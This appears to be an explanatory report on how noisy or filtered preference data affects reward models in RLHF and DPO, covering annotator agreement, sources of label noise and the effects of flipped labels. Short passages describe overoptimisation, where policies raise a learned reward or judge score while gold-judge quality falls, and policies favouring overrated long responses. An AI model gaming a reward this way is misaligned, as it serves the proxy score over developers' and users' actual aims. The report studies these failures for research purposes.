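# How noisy or filtered preference data affects reward model generalisation to deployment

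## How does a reward model learn from comparisons, and where is it used?

A reward model is a language model adapted to output a numerical score instead of text. It scores a response to a given prompt, and a higher score is supposed to mean that people would like the response more. Developers train it on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected, usually by a paid annotator and sometimes by another AI system. They then use the scores to train a second language model, the policy, to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to summarisation and general-purpose assistants.

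Raters find it easier to compare answers than to grade them. As Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a rater may be sure which of two answers is safer but unable to say whether one deserves 7.3 or 8.1. However, comparisons record little information. Some labels are wrong, some are arbitrary choices between equally good answers, and some mostly reflect which response was longer. Developers often filter out such pairs before training. Both the bad labels and their removal change what the reward model learns. These changes matter most for responses that nobody compared, which make up nearly all of what the model scores in use.

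### One preference pair, from label to loss

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained policies to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old wants tips for his first ever date tomorrow, when he plans to cycle to the beach with a girl he met at a festival. Summary A mentions the first date, the cycling and his nerves, and includes his question about what to do and bring. Summary B mentions a beach date with a girl he met a few days ago, and includes much the same question. Suppose a labeller picks A, perhaps because B leaves out that this is his first date. The resulting preference pair has the post as its prompt, A as the chosen summary and B as the rejected one. It doesn't record why the labeller preferred A or how strongly.

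The team released 64,832 such comparisons. They built the reward model by adding a randomly initialised layer to a language model already fine-tuned on summaries. This layer outputs a single number for the whole summary.

Training needs a rule that connects scores to labels. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring A to B depend only on the difference between their scores:

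$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The reward margin, $m$, is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The training loss on a pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$, the negative log of the probability the model gives to the recorded label. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs.

If the untrained model gives both summaries the same score, the margin is 0, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.693. Once training has raised A's score two points above B's, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.127. If the labeller had clicked on B by mistake, the same scores would give a margin of −2 and a loss of 2.127. The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin has magnitude $1 - \sigma(m)$, which is 0.5, 0.12 and 0.88 in these three cases. A pair therefore affects the model more when the model's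 scores disagree more strongly with the label, whether the pair is mislabelled or just hard to rank.

Comparisons also determine only the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding any constant to all of those scores leaves every preference probability unchanged, as Zhao shows, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. In *Rufus-Air*, an account of how an Amazon team trained an open model, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran one reward model over several public preference datasets. Chosen responses in the dataset HH-RLHF averaged −4.23, while rejected responses in another, Arena Human Preference, averaged 12.08. This doesn't show that the rejected responses were better, because the two datasets have different prompts and their scores have no common zero point.

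### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use is best-of-N. The policy writes N summaries of the beach post, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy. It writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the weights so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues did not maximise the raw score. They subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model where training started:

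$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the post, $y$ the summary, $\pi$ the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ the supervised model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for drifting from the supervised model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output. It also keeps the summaries close to those the reward model was trained on, because the model's scores are less trustworthy elsewhere.

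A reward model can also label new data. The policy answers new prompts, the reward model labels which answer is chosen in place of an annotator, and the new pairs are used in another round of training. Any mistake the reward model makes on these pairs becomes a wrong label in the next dataset.

### Learned rewards beside checkers and AI judges

Much recent training doesn't use learned rewards, because a program can check a mathematical answer or run tests on code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book, advises making tasks checkable wherever possible and reserving learned rewards for open-ended helpfulness. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that every prompt in the model's reinforcement learning had a programmatic check, so the developers never had to train a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal".

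Learned reward models are still used for tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically. Chang and colleagues trained a model in eight stages, with checkable mathematics and code early on and a learned reward model in the last stage, to limit how long the policy could exploit it. That last stage raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended prompts, from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. But the team had to choose the training prompts carefully. When they used prompts from HelpSteer3, a more varied dataset, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse, and the reward model could not reliably judge prompts with complicated constraints. They settled on HH-RLHF prompts and added a penalty for length.

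Other developers combine several reward signals. *GLM-5* (2026) uses fixed rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models, which are language models that write out an evaluation. The outcome models give steadier signals and train efficiently, but they are easier to exploit than the generative models, whose signals vary more. AI judges can also depend on preference data. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a generative judge trained on curated preference pairs with a loss much like the one above, so wrong labels can affect it in the same way. A learned reward can work even where a checker is available. In the experiments of *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training on mathematics and chat prompts together under a single reward model kept the gains in mathematics and added most of the gains in open-ended answers.

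### The deployment distribution

The reward model in the Amazon recipe came from another project, Skywork. It learned from one collection of pairs and then scored a different model's answers to a different set of prompts. A reward model's deployment distribution consists of the prompts and responses it scores in use. It can differ from the training data in several ways, which require different tests.

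Under prompt shift, the prompts a reward model is used on differ from those it was trained on. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, created this shift by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles. Prompt shift also occurs in ordinary practice. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained the reward model for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, on 33,000 prompts, some written by labellers. They then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts that came only from users of the company's interface.

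Under response shift, the prompts stay the same but a different model writes the answers. Lin and colleagues kept the prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, had two versions of Llama 3 8B answer them, and asked GPT-4 which answers were better. One version had gone through preference training, but it had not been optimised against the reward models under test.

Optimisation-induced shift begins when a policy is trained, or samples are selected, to raise a particular reward model's score. This favours responses that the model overrates. If it overrates long summaries, for example, long summaries become common, and an error that affected a few test pairs now affects a large share of what the model scores. Fresh comparisons from the current policy would help, but most of the comparisons that Ouyang and colleagues used came from supervised policies, with only some from policies already trained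 on the reward. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the problem as covariate shift, in which the inputs change while the rule that labels them does not. When the reward model cannot represent true preferences exactly, the best fit to the original policy's responses differs from the best fit to the later policy's responses, and even unlimited data from the original policy does not remove that difference.

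The generalisation gap puts a number on the damage. Write $P$ for the training distribution and $Q$ for the deployment distribution:

$$\text{gap}(r) = \text{error}_Q(r) - \text{error}_P(r)$$

A reward model that misranks 25% of new pairs drawn from $P$ and 35% of pairs drawn from $Q$ has a gap of 10 percentage points. Statistics textbooks often use the same phrase for the difference in error between a training sample and new data from the same source. This report follows Zhao's definition for reward models, which compares error on the responses behind the training comparisons with error on the optimised policy's responses.

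A small gap doesn't prove that a reward model is good. Noisy labels could raise the errors to 36% and 38%, which would shrink the gap to 2 points but make the model worse on both distributions. Filtering also complicates the comparison, because removing pairs changes $P$. It can reduce label noise but also remove the kinds of response that the policy will later produce. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) treats these effects separately. In its theory, the error from shift depends on both how well the reward model fits its training distribution and how well that distribution covers the policy's responses.

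### What each measurement measures

Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the reward model scores the chosen response higher, with chance at 50%. Citing work from 2022, Lambert and Calandra report in *The Alignment Ceiling* that accuracy on held-out data usually peaks at 60 to 75%. Accuracy does not measure how far apart the two scores are, and it is only as reliable as the test labels. If a tenth of the labels are flipped at random, a perfect reward model scores 90%. Most importantly, accuracy measures performance only on the test pairs, which typically resemble the training pairs far more than they resemble the output of an optimised policy.

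A gold-model score measures the quality of the policy's output. The experimenter uses a stronger or cleaner reward model as a stand-in for true preferences, trains the policy against a weaker one, and scores the results with the gold model. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against ordinary language-model judges earned ever higher rewards from those judges while their rewards from the gold-standard judge began to fall, a pattern known as overoptimisation. Gold-model scoring takes little enough compute to repeat at every step of training, but it cannot detect errors that both models share.

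A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a human or AI judge prefers the policy's response to a baseline's. It measures the reward model only indirectly, through the policy. People preferred the summaries of Stiennon and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The choice of baseline affects the win rate considerably. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but in only 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. Response length also affects the win rate, and correcting for it lowered the summarisation policies' win rates by about 5 percentage points.

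These numbers need not rise and fall together, and Lambert and Calandra count the assumption that they do among the basic weaknesses of RLHF.

### DPO and the reward model inside it

Many experiments on noisy preferences train no separate reward model at all. They use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy straight to the pairs. The derivation starts from the penalised objective above, with the starting model now written as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises the objective has a known form:

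$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the reference model tilted towards high rewards, with $Z(x)$ making the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. Put what remains into the Bradley-Terry loss and the result is the DPO loss, with $y_w$ the chosen and $y_l$ the rejected response:

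$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has raised the log-probability of summary A by 12 and lowered that of summary B by 8, both relative to the reference model. The margin is then $0.1 \times (12 + 8) = 2$, and the loss is again 0.127. The implicit reward model is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It can score any pair, so experimenters can measure its pairwise accuracy as they would for any other reward model.

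Lin and colleagues found that implicit and explicit reward models were about equally accurate on held-out pairs from the training dataset, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments, but the implicit model lost more accuracy under distribution shift. They then used each kind to label new pairs for two further rounds of DPO on a 2-billion-parameter model. The policy trained on the explicit model's labels had a 13.9% win rate against GPT-4 on a benchmark that corrects for length, compared with 11.1% for the policy trained on the implicit model's labels.

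A DPO experiment with flipped labels is therefore good evidence about how those labels affect a policy. It is weaker evidence about how they affect a separate reward model, because standard DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and doesn't score the new responses the policy writes as it changes. Chang and colleagues chose reinforcement learning over DPO for their final stage so that the reward would apply to the policy's own responses.

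## Where does noise in preference data come from, and how much is there?

A label is noisy when it differs from the judgement the developer wanted to record. This definition fits a labeller who clicks the wrong summary of the beach post, but it fits less well when two careful people would choose differently or when neither response should be preferred. Much of the evidence on how often each of these cases occurs comes from HH-RLHF, a dataset for which Anthropic asked crowdworkers to compare chatbot replies, partly for helpfulness and partly for harmlessness.

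### Kinds of noise

Some noise comes from labelling mistakes, where a correct label exists but the dataset has it the wrong way round. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) give an example from HH-RLHF in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*. A user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen reply suggests talking to the dog and letting it explain what it needs, while the rejected reply suggests a large dog bed, a pillow and toys. Software can cause the same kind of error. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, mentions a scoring bug in the UltraFeedback dataset. Correcting it changed which response the ratings favoured in nearly half of all examples.

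Another user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One reply asks what kind of running they are interested in, and the other asks what kind of program they want. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) scored this pair with ten reward models in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* and found an average margin of 0.0027. The only correct label is a tie, but a dataset of chosen and rejected responses cannot record ties, so the label it holds is close to random even though nobody made a mistake.

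Sometimes both responses are bad, but the annotator still has to choose one. For example, a user who plans to rob a neighbour asks whether to go late at night, and both replies offer advice. Someone judging harmlessness should reject both. Vague prompts cause a related problem. Given the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response introduces itself as a database server, while another prints a command prompt and waits. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classes this as an underspecified task because both responses follow a valid reading of the prompt. No label is correct until the user explains which reading they meant. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to skip prompts whose task was very unclear.

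Systematic bias pushes many labels in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other explains in 53 words that it depends on the person. If the instructions ask for concise advice but annotators keep picking the long answer because it looks thorough, their labels are consistently wrong. Without such instructions, it's hard to tell whether annotators are biased or prefer more detail. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) raises this worry about early summarisation work, where labellers may have rewarded complete summaries without considering how well they compressed the post. It proposes checking whether word counts correlate with ratings. A correlation would be a warning sign but not proof, since longer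 summaries may be better.

People can also disagree without anyone being wrong. For example, a visitor to San Diego asks for more things to do. The chosen reply recommends Legoland and the zoo, and the rejected one recommends shopping and craft beer. The correct label depends on the visitor.

### How often annotators agree

Developers usually report agreement, the share of pairs on which two people make the same choice. This share depends heavily on which people are compared. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced HH-RLHF, compares Anthropic's researchers with its crowdworkers. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compares crowdworkers with one another, and *RMB* (2024) does the same for the students who annotated its reward model benchmark.

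| Source | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* | Researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labellers with researchers, on summaries from one model | 77% ± 2 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other, on the same summaries | 73% ± 4 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labellers with each other, in the training data | 72% |
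| Ouyang and colleagues | Labellers who produced the training data, with each other | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Labellers who produced none of it, with each other | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers giving one overall preference | 61.65% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers judging helpfulness and safety separately | 69.00% and 66.53% |
| *RMB* | Students judging helpfulness and harmlessness | 70% and 86% |

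Anthropic chose crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations and did not filter them by agreement. The crowdworkers' quality probably improved during the project, so the 63% agreement rate is an average over a changing workforce. Carelessness cannot explain all of the disagreement. In the summarisation project, researchers agreed with each other no more often than they agreed with the labellers, and Stiennon and colleagues attributed much of the noise to difficult, subjective comparisons. Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same policy trained with reinforcement learning, and about 80% of the time when one came from a supervised model and the other from a person. Pairs from an optimised policy, which matter most for deployment, were therefore among the hardest to label.

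Researchers agreed about 95% of the time after discussing the comparisons. *Methodological reflections* advises caution about that number, and people who have just discussed a comparison are no longer judging it independently. Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked. In *Safe RLHF*, it rose when crowdworkers no longer had to weigh helpfulness against safety in a single choice.

Older agreement rates can look worse than they are. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers agreed with hired labellers 38% to 46% of the time, depending on the task. But the labellers were picking the best of four responses, so chance agreement was 25% rather than the 50% expected when choosing between two.

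None of these figures compares annotators with the people who will use the model. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labellers could misread what a user wanted because they saw only the prompt. In their tests, reward models trained on four groups of labellers predicted the choices of a fifth group with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. Most of what the models learned therefore carried over to new labellers, although all of the labellers worked under the same instructions.

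### Why disagreement is not an error rate

Suppose every pair has a correct label and each annotator gets it wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement $a$ is

$$a = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

Agreement of 73% then implies an error rate of 16%, not 27%. The 63% agreement for HH-RLHF implies an error rate of about 25% if researchers and crowdworkers err equally often, but 37% if the researchers are always right.

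The same 73% agreement rate can arise without any errors. If 54% of pairs are exact ties and annotators guess on them, they agree on half of the ties and all of the other pairs. The rate would also be 73% if, in every pair, 84% of people sincerely preferred one response and the rest preferred the other. The Bradley-Terry model also implies disagreement. At a margin of 1, the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance of being preferred, so two annotators would agree only 61% of the time.

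We can't tell which of these explanations applies from an agreement figure alone, and they call for different remedies. If one annotator makes a mistake, additional annotators can outvote it. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. But adding annotators can't identify a better response when two are equally good, and when annotators differ in taste, a majority vote hides the minority's preference.

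High agreement can also hide errors. Annotators who all favour longer responses agree perfectly, but they are wrong whenever the shorter one is better. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* warns against evaluating a policy with the same labellers who provided its training data, because the policy may have learned to exploit quirks in how they label.

### What annotators disagree about

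Zhang and colleagues studied why annotators disagree, using two datasets with several annotations per pair: MultiPref (10,000 pairs, four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs, three to five annotators each). They called a pair diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless every annotator had only a slight preference or none. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were diverging. They then sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories in four classes.

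| Class | Category | Example of what divides annotators | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | Two ways to act as a database server | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on necklaces | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | A numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
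| Style | Complexity | How technically to explain Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Whether to describe physical discipline for pets | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | How to reject a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
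| Errors | Hallucinations and other mistakes | A faulty algorithm in number theory | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one pair can have several causes. The last category covers mistakes in the responses, which some annotators miss or consider less serious. Verbosity is the most common cause in both datasets. Annotators as a group may lean towards longer answers, but individuals often differ on how much detail they want.

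Zhang and colleagues conclude that over 75% of disagreements involve individual preferences or unclear prompts, and that treating disagreement as simple noise is a mistake. Their evidence supports the second claim better than the 75% figure. Their definition of "diverging" excludes many near-ties. It's also easy to find some difference in length or format between two responses, but that difference may not have caused the disagreement. When three of the researchers independently classified 50 further pairs from each dataset, their agreement was moderate, with kappa scores of 0.59 and 0.58 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

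### Six sources of unreliability in HH-RLHF

Yeh and colleagues searched HH-RLHF for labels that looked wrong by running eight highly ranked reward models over the dataset. On 7% of pairs, no model agreed with the human label, and on another 19%, only one to three did. Together these groups made up 39% of the harmlessness data and 21% of the helpfulness data. Three annotators then judged 160 pairs drawn from all levels of agreement. They explained their choices and could answer "both are good" or "both are bad".

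From these explanations the team identified six sources of unreliability:

- mislabelling by the original annotator
- highly subjective questions, such as the one about San Diego
- different criteria, as when one reply asks follow-up questions about laundry and the other gives immediate advice
- different thresholds, as when some annotators accept two thin answers about Black Friday sales and others reject both
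- harmful suggestions in both responses
- misinformation or irrelevant material in both responses

Mislabelling accounted for 64% of the examined cases where all eight models and most of the new annotators opposed the original label. Where the new annotators disagreed among themselves, mislabelling accounted for only 2%. The main causes there were different thresholds (37%), different criteria (29%) and subjective questions (28%). When annotators found both responses bad, the usual reasons were harmful suggestions (39%) and misinformation or irrelevance (36%).

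The result therefore does not imply a 26% error rate. Even if 64% of the pairs that no model agreed with were mislabelled, they would make up less than 5% of the dataset. Other pairs may also be mislabelled, and the reward models can make the same mistakes as each other. The models also cannot answer that both responses are bad, which may explain why they disagreed more on harmlessness.

Wang and colleagues reached a similar figure for HH-RLHF by training ten reward models on the dataset and finding that the average margin was negative for about 25% of the training pairs. The original labels matched GPT-4's on only 16.4% of the 500 validation pairs with the lowest margins, 54.4% of those with margins near zero and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. If GPT-4 is right, very negative margins are a fairly good sign of a wrong label. Margins near zero mostly indicate weak preferences.

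### Choice blindness

An annotator may also have no firm preference. Wu tested this by adapting a psychology experiment in which people chose between faces and usually failed to notice when the experimenter swapped their choice for the other face. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After some choices, Wu showed participants the selected response alone and asked them to justify choosing it. In four trials per person, Wu instead showed the response they had not chosen, under a heading that presented it as their selection.

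The 50 participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of them reported none. In one trial, a participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page instead showed an answer claiming that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant defended it as specific and accurate.

This suggests that many of these judgements are weakly held, and that people can fluently justify a choice they never made. A written justification is therefore poor evidence that a label reflects a considered preference. Asking annotators to explain a displayed choice would also catch few recording errors.

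But 91% is not an error rate for ordinary labelling, because the swap came after the participant had chosen and normal annotation involves no swap. Wu did not ask people to judge the same pair twice, so the experiment doesn't measure how often their choices would change. Some participants may have forgotten the wording or trusted the website over their memory. Others seem to have noticed and kept quiet, since nine people who reported no swaps during the task described the manipulation afterwards. The scoring was also strict. Criticising the displayed response counted as detection only if the participant explicitly said they hadn't chosen it. Wu argues that silent suspicion makes no difference because annotation platforms store only labels, but this argument is relevant only if something has already altered the label.

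The participants' original choices are more relevant to ordinary labelling. They matched the HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, though the mismatches again include slips, ties and differences in taste.

### Estimates from an automatic detector

Reading pairs individually is too slow for a whole dataset. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead used Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions. Cleanlab flagged 1.44% of samples in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.58% in HelpSteer, 6.09% in UltraFeedback, 38.97% in HH-RLHF and 47.77% in SHP, which infers preferences from Reddit votes.

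The two high figures cannot be taken as flip rates. If 39% of HH-RLHF's labels were flipped at random, even a perfect reward model would match only 61% of them. Yet a DPO model that Yeh and colleagues trained on the original data matched 72% of the test labels. Random flips can therefore affect at most about 28% of those labels, and the true rate is probably lower because the model also makes mistakes.

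The way the detector counts samples may explain part of the excess. Pan and colleagues list 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF, exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs that Wu reports, so the detector apparently evaluated each response separately. But a chosen response only has to be better than the other response in its pair. If both help with a burglary, the less harmful one can be correctly labelled as chosen and still look mislabelled on its own. The three datasets with low estimates have ratings for individual responses, which suit this kind of detector better.

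A low noise estimate doesn't mean that annotators agree. Cleanlab flagged under 4% of HelpSteer, while annotators disagreed on 24% of pairs in its successor, HelpSteer2. A detector trained on the labels can also miss systematic errors. If most annotators favour longer responses, the detector learns to predict that preference and may flag the labels of the few who preferred a better, shorter answer.

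## What do wrong labels do to the preferences a reward model learns?

Nobody knows exactly how many labels in a real preference dataset are wrong, so experimenters take a dataset as it stands and swap the chosen and rejected responses in a known share of its pairs. If the swaps are random, simple algebra is enough to work out what a perfectly fitted reward model would learn. Trained models mostly follow the same pattern at moderate flip rates, although the usual way of reporting their accuracy understates the damage.

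### What random flips do to one pair

Suppose 90% of careful labellers would choose summary A of the beach post, so $P = 0.9$. An error then swaps each recorded label with probability $p$, whatever the summaries contain. The dataset can record A as chosen in two ways. Either the labeller prefers A and the label survives, which has probability $(1-p)P$, or the labeller prefers B and the error swaps the label, which has probability $p(1-P)$. The observed probability is the sum:

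$$\tilde P = (1-p)P + p(1-P) = p + (1-2p)P$$

At a flip rate of 30%, this is $0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.66$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the margin that produces a probability $P$ is $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, so the ideal margin falls from 2.20 to 0.66. (The probability and the margin share the same digits by coincidence.)

Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens to the order:

$$\tilde P - \tfrac12 = (1-2p)\left(P - \tfrac12\right)$$

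When the flip rate $p$ is below 50%, the factor $1-2p$ is positive, so the response that most labellers prefer still wins most of the recorded comparisons. At 50%, either response is equally likely to win, and above 50%, the response that most labellers prefer loses most of the recorded comparisons.

The margins do not all shrink by the same proportion:

| True probability | True margin | Ideal margin at 30% flips | Share of margin kept |
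|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.41 | 37% |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.66 | 30% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.83 | 18% |

Even the most obvious pair has the wrong label 30% of the time, so no ideal margin can exceed $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85. A pair that 99% of people agree on looks only slightly clearer than one that 90% agree on.

### Why the scores depend on which pairs were compared

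The unequal shrinkage causes a second problem. Bradley-Terry margins have to add up, because each one is a difference between two scores. If A beats B by 2.20 and B beats C by 2.20, then A must beat C by 4.39, which corresponds to a 0.988 probability that A is preferred to C.

With 30% of labels flipped, A beats B and B beats C 66% of the time each. In the Bradley-Terry model, each of these win rates corresponds to a score margin of 0.66, so A should beat C by a margin of 1.33, or 79% of the time. In the flipped data, A beats C only 69.5% of the time, a margin of 0.82. No set of three scores fits all three win rates, so the data no longer follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

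The best available fit then depends on the mix of comparisons. If the dataset compares only A with B and B with C, the fitted gap between A and C is 1.33. If it compares only A with C, the gap is 0.82. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, the gap is about 1.0.

This can even put responses in the wrong order. Suppose another response, D, truly beats C by 5.0, which makes it better than A. Labellers compare D only with C, while A's score comes from the chain through B. The flips reduce D's lead over C to 0.83, but A's lead over C is 1.33, so the fitted model ranks A above D. Most labels are still correct for every pair compared, and more comparisons of the same kind would not correct the ranking.

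In most preference datasets, pairs are linked by features that many responses share, such as an apology or a worked example, rather than by chains of responses to one prompt. The reward model has to learn how much each feature should affect the reward. It will tend to undervalue a feature that appears mainly in comparisons where one response is strongly preferred, because flipped labels shrink large reward differences the most.

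*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulates comparisons in which the margin is a weighted sum of 10 or 50 features, with flip rates of up to 40%. When the features follow a Gaussian distribution, random flips make the learned weights too small but leave them, on average, in the right proportions. A corrected loss can therefore improve the scale and calibration of the scores, but not the proportions of the weights. This depends on the Gaussian assumption, which a yes-or-no feature such as whether a response refuses the request does not satisfy.

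### Why noisy labels require more data

Suppose several labellers judge the beach summaries and the majority decides. Without flips, the majority of three labels is right 97% of the time. When 30% of labels are flipped, it is right only 73% of the time, and reaching 97% takes about 30 labels.

For pairs whose preference probability is close to one half, the number of labels needed grows as $1/(1-2p)^2$, where $p$ is the flip rate. Flips multiply the probability's distance from one half by $1-2p$ but barely change the random variation in the labels, and the variation in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels. Compared with no flips, a flip rate of 10% requires 1.6 times as many labels, 30% requires 6 times and 40% requires 25 times.

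A reward model doesn't need 30 labels on every pair, because it can combine evidence from similar pairs. A large dataset may therefore hold enough comparisons for the model to rank most responses correctly even if many labels are flipped. A small dataset, or a rare type of prompt within a large one, has fewer extra comparisons to offset the wrong labels.

### Accuracy with 30% of labels flipped

In an early systematic test, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained separate reward models on four public datasets. The models ranged from 350 million to 7 billion parameters, with both a base and a chat version at the largest size. The table gives each model's accuracy on the evaluation set after 30% of the labels were flipped, as a percentage of its peak accuracy.

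| Training data | OPT 350M | TinyLlama 1B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |

Shen and colleagues concluded that all four datasets were "extremely noise invariant" and that performance held up until 30% to 40% of labels were flipped. That overstates the result, because a percentage of peak accuracy includes the accuracy a model would get by guessing.

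Suppose a model trained on the original labels reaches a peak accuracy of 70%. Guessing would be 50% accurate, which is already 71% of that peak. A model that kept 78.9% of the peak, the lowest figure in the table, would be 55.2% accurate and would keep only 26% of the original model's 20-point gain over guessing. A model that kept 95.4% of the peak would be 66.8% accurate and would keep 84% of the gain.

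The 7B base model lost the most on both HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF, so the table doesn't show that larger models cope better with noise. Its chat version lost much less, but that version had already been trained with RLHF on part of HH-RLHF, so it may have learned some of those preferences before it was trained on any flipped labels.

Shen and colleagues also tested the models on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs sorted into categories such as chat, safety and reasoning. Accuracy on ordinary chat and safety pairs did not drop much until 40% of the training labels were flipped. Most of the models already performed too poorly on the reasoning pairs and the harder chat pairs to allow a useful comparison. The apparent robustness therefore comes mainly from the easier categories.

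### Confidence and calibration

Accuracy falls slowly because it depends only on the sign of the margin. Shen and colleagues found that the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 as the flip rate rose, for every model size and dataset. As the algebra would suggest, the models became less certain but did not learn reversed preferences. The shift was fastest in models trained on HH-RLHF and LMSYS. For HH-RLHF, Shen and colleagues suggest this may be because the labels were noisier from the start.

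A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For instance, among pairs where it gives one response a 70% chance of being preferred, that response should be chosen 70% of the time. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and actual rates, calculated after grouping predictions by probability. For Llama 2 7B chat trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench, the noise improved calibration, with this error falling from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of them flipped.

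The improvement is possible because the original model's probabilities were poorly calibrated on the benchmark. For example, a model that gives 90% to pairs it ranks correctly only 75% of the time is 15 points overconfident. Suppose flipped labels lower the 90% to 66%, and the model now ranks 74% of those pairs correctly. It is then 8 points underconfident. Its calibration error has almost halved, even though it ranks slightly worse and separates strong preferences from weak ones less well. If the model had started out well calibrated, its calibration would have worsened too.

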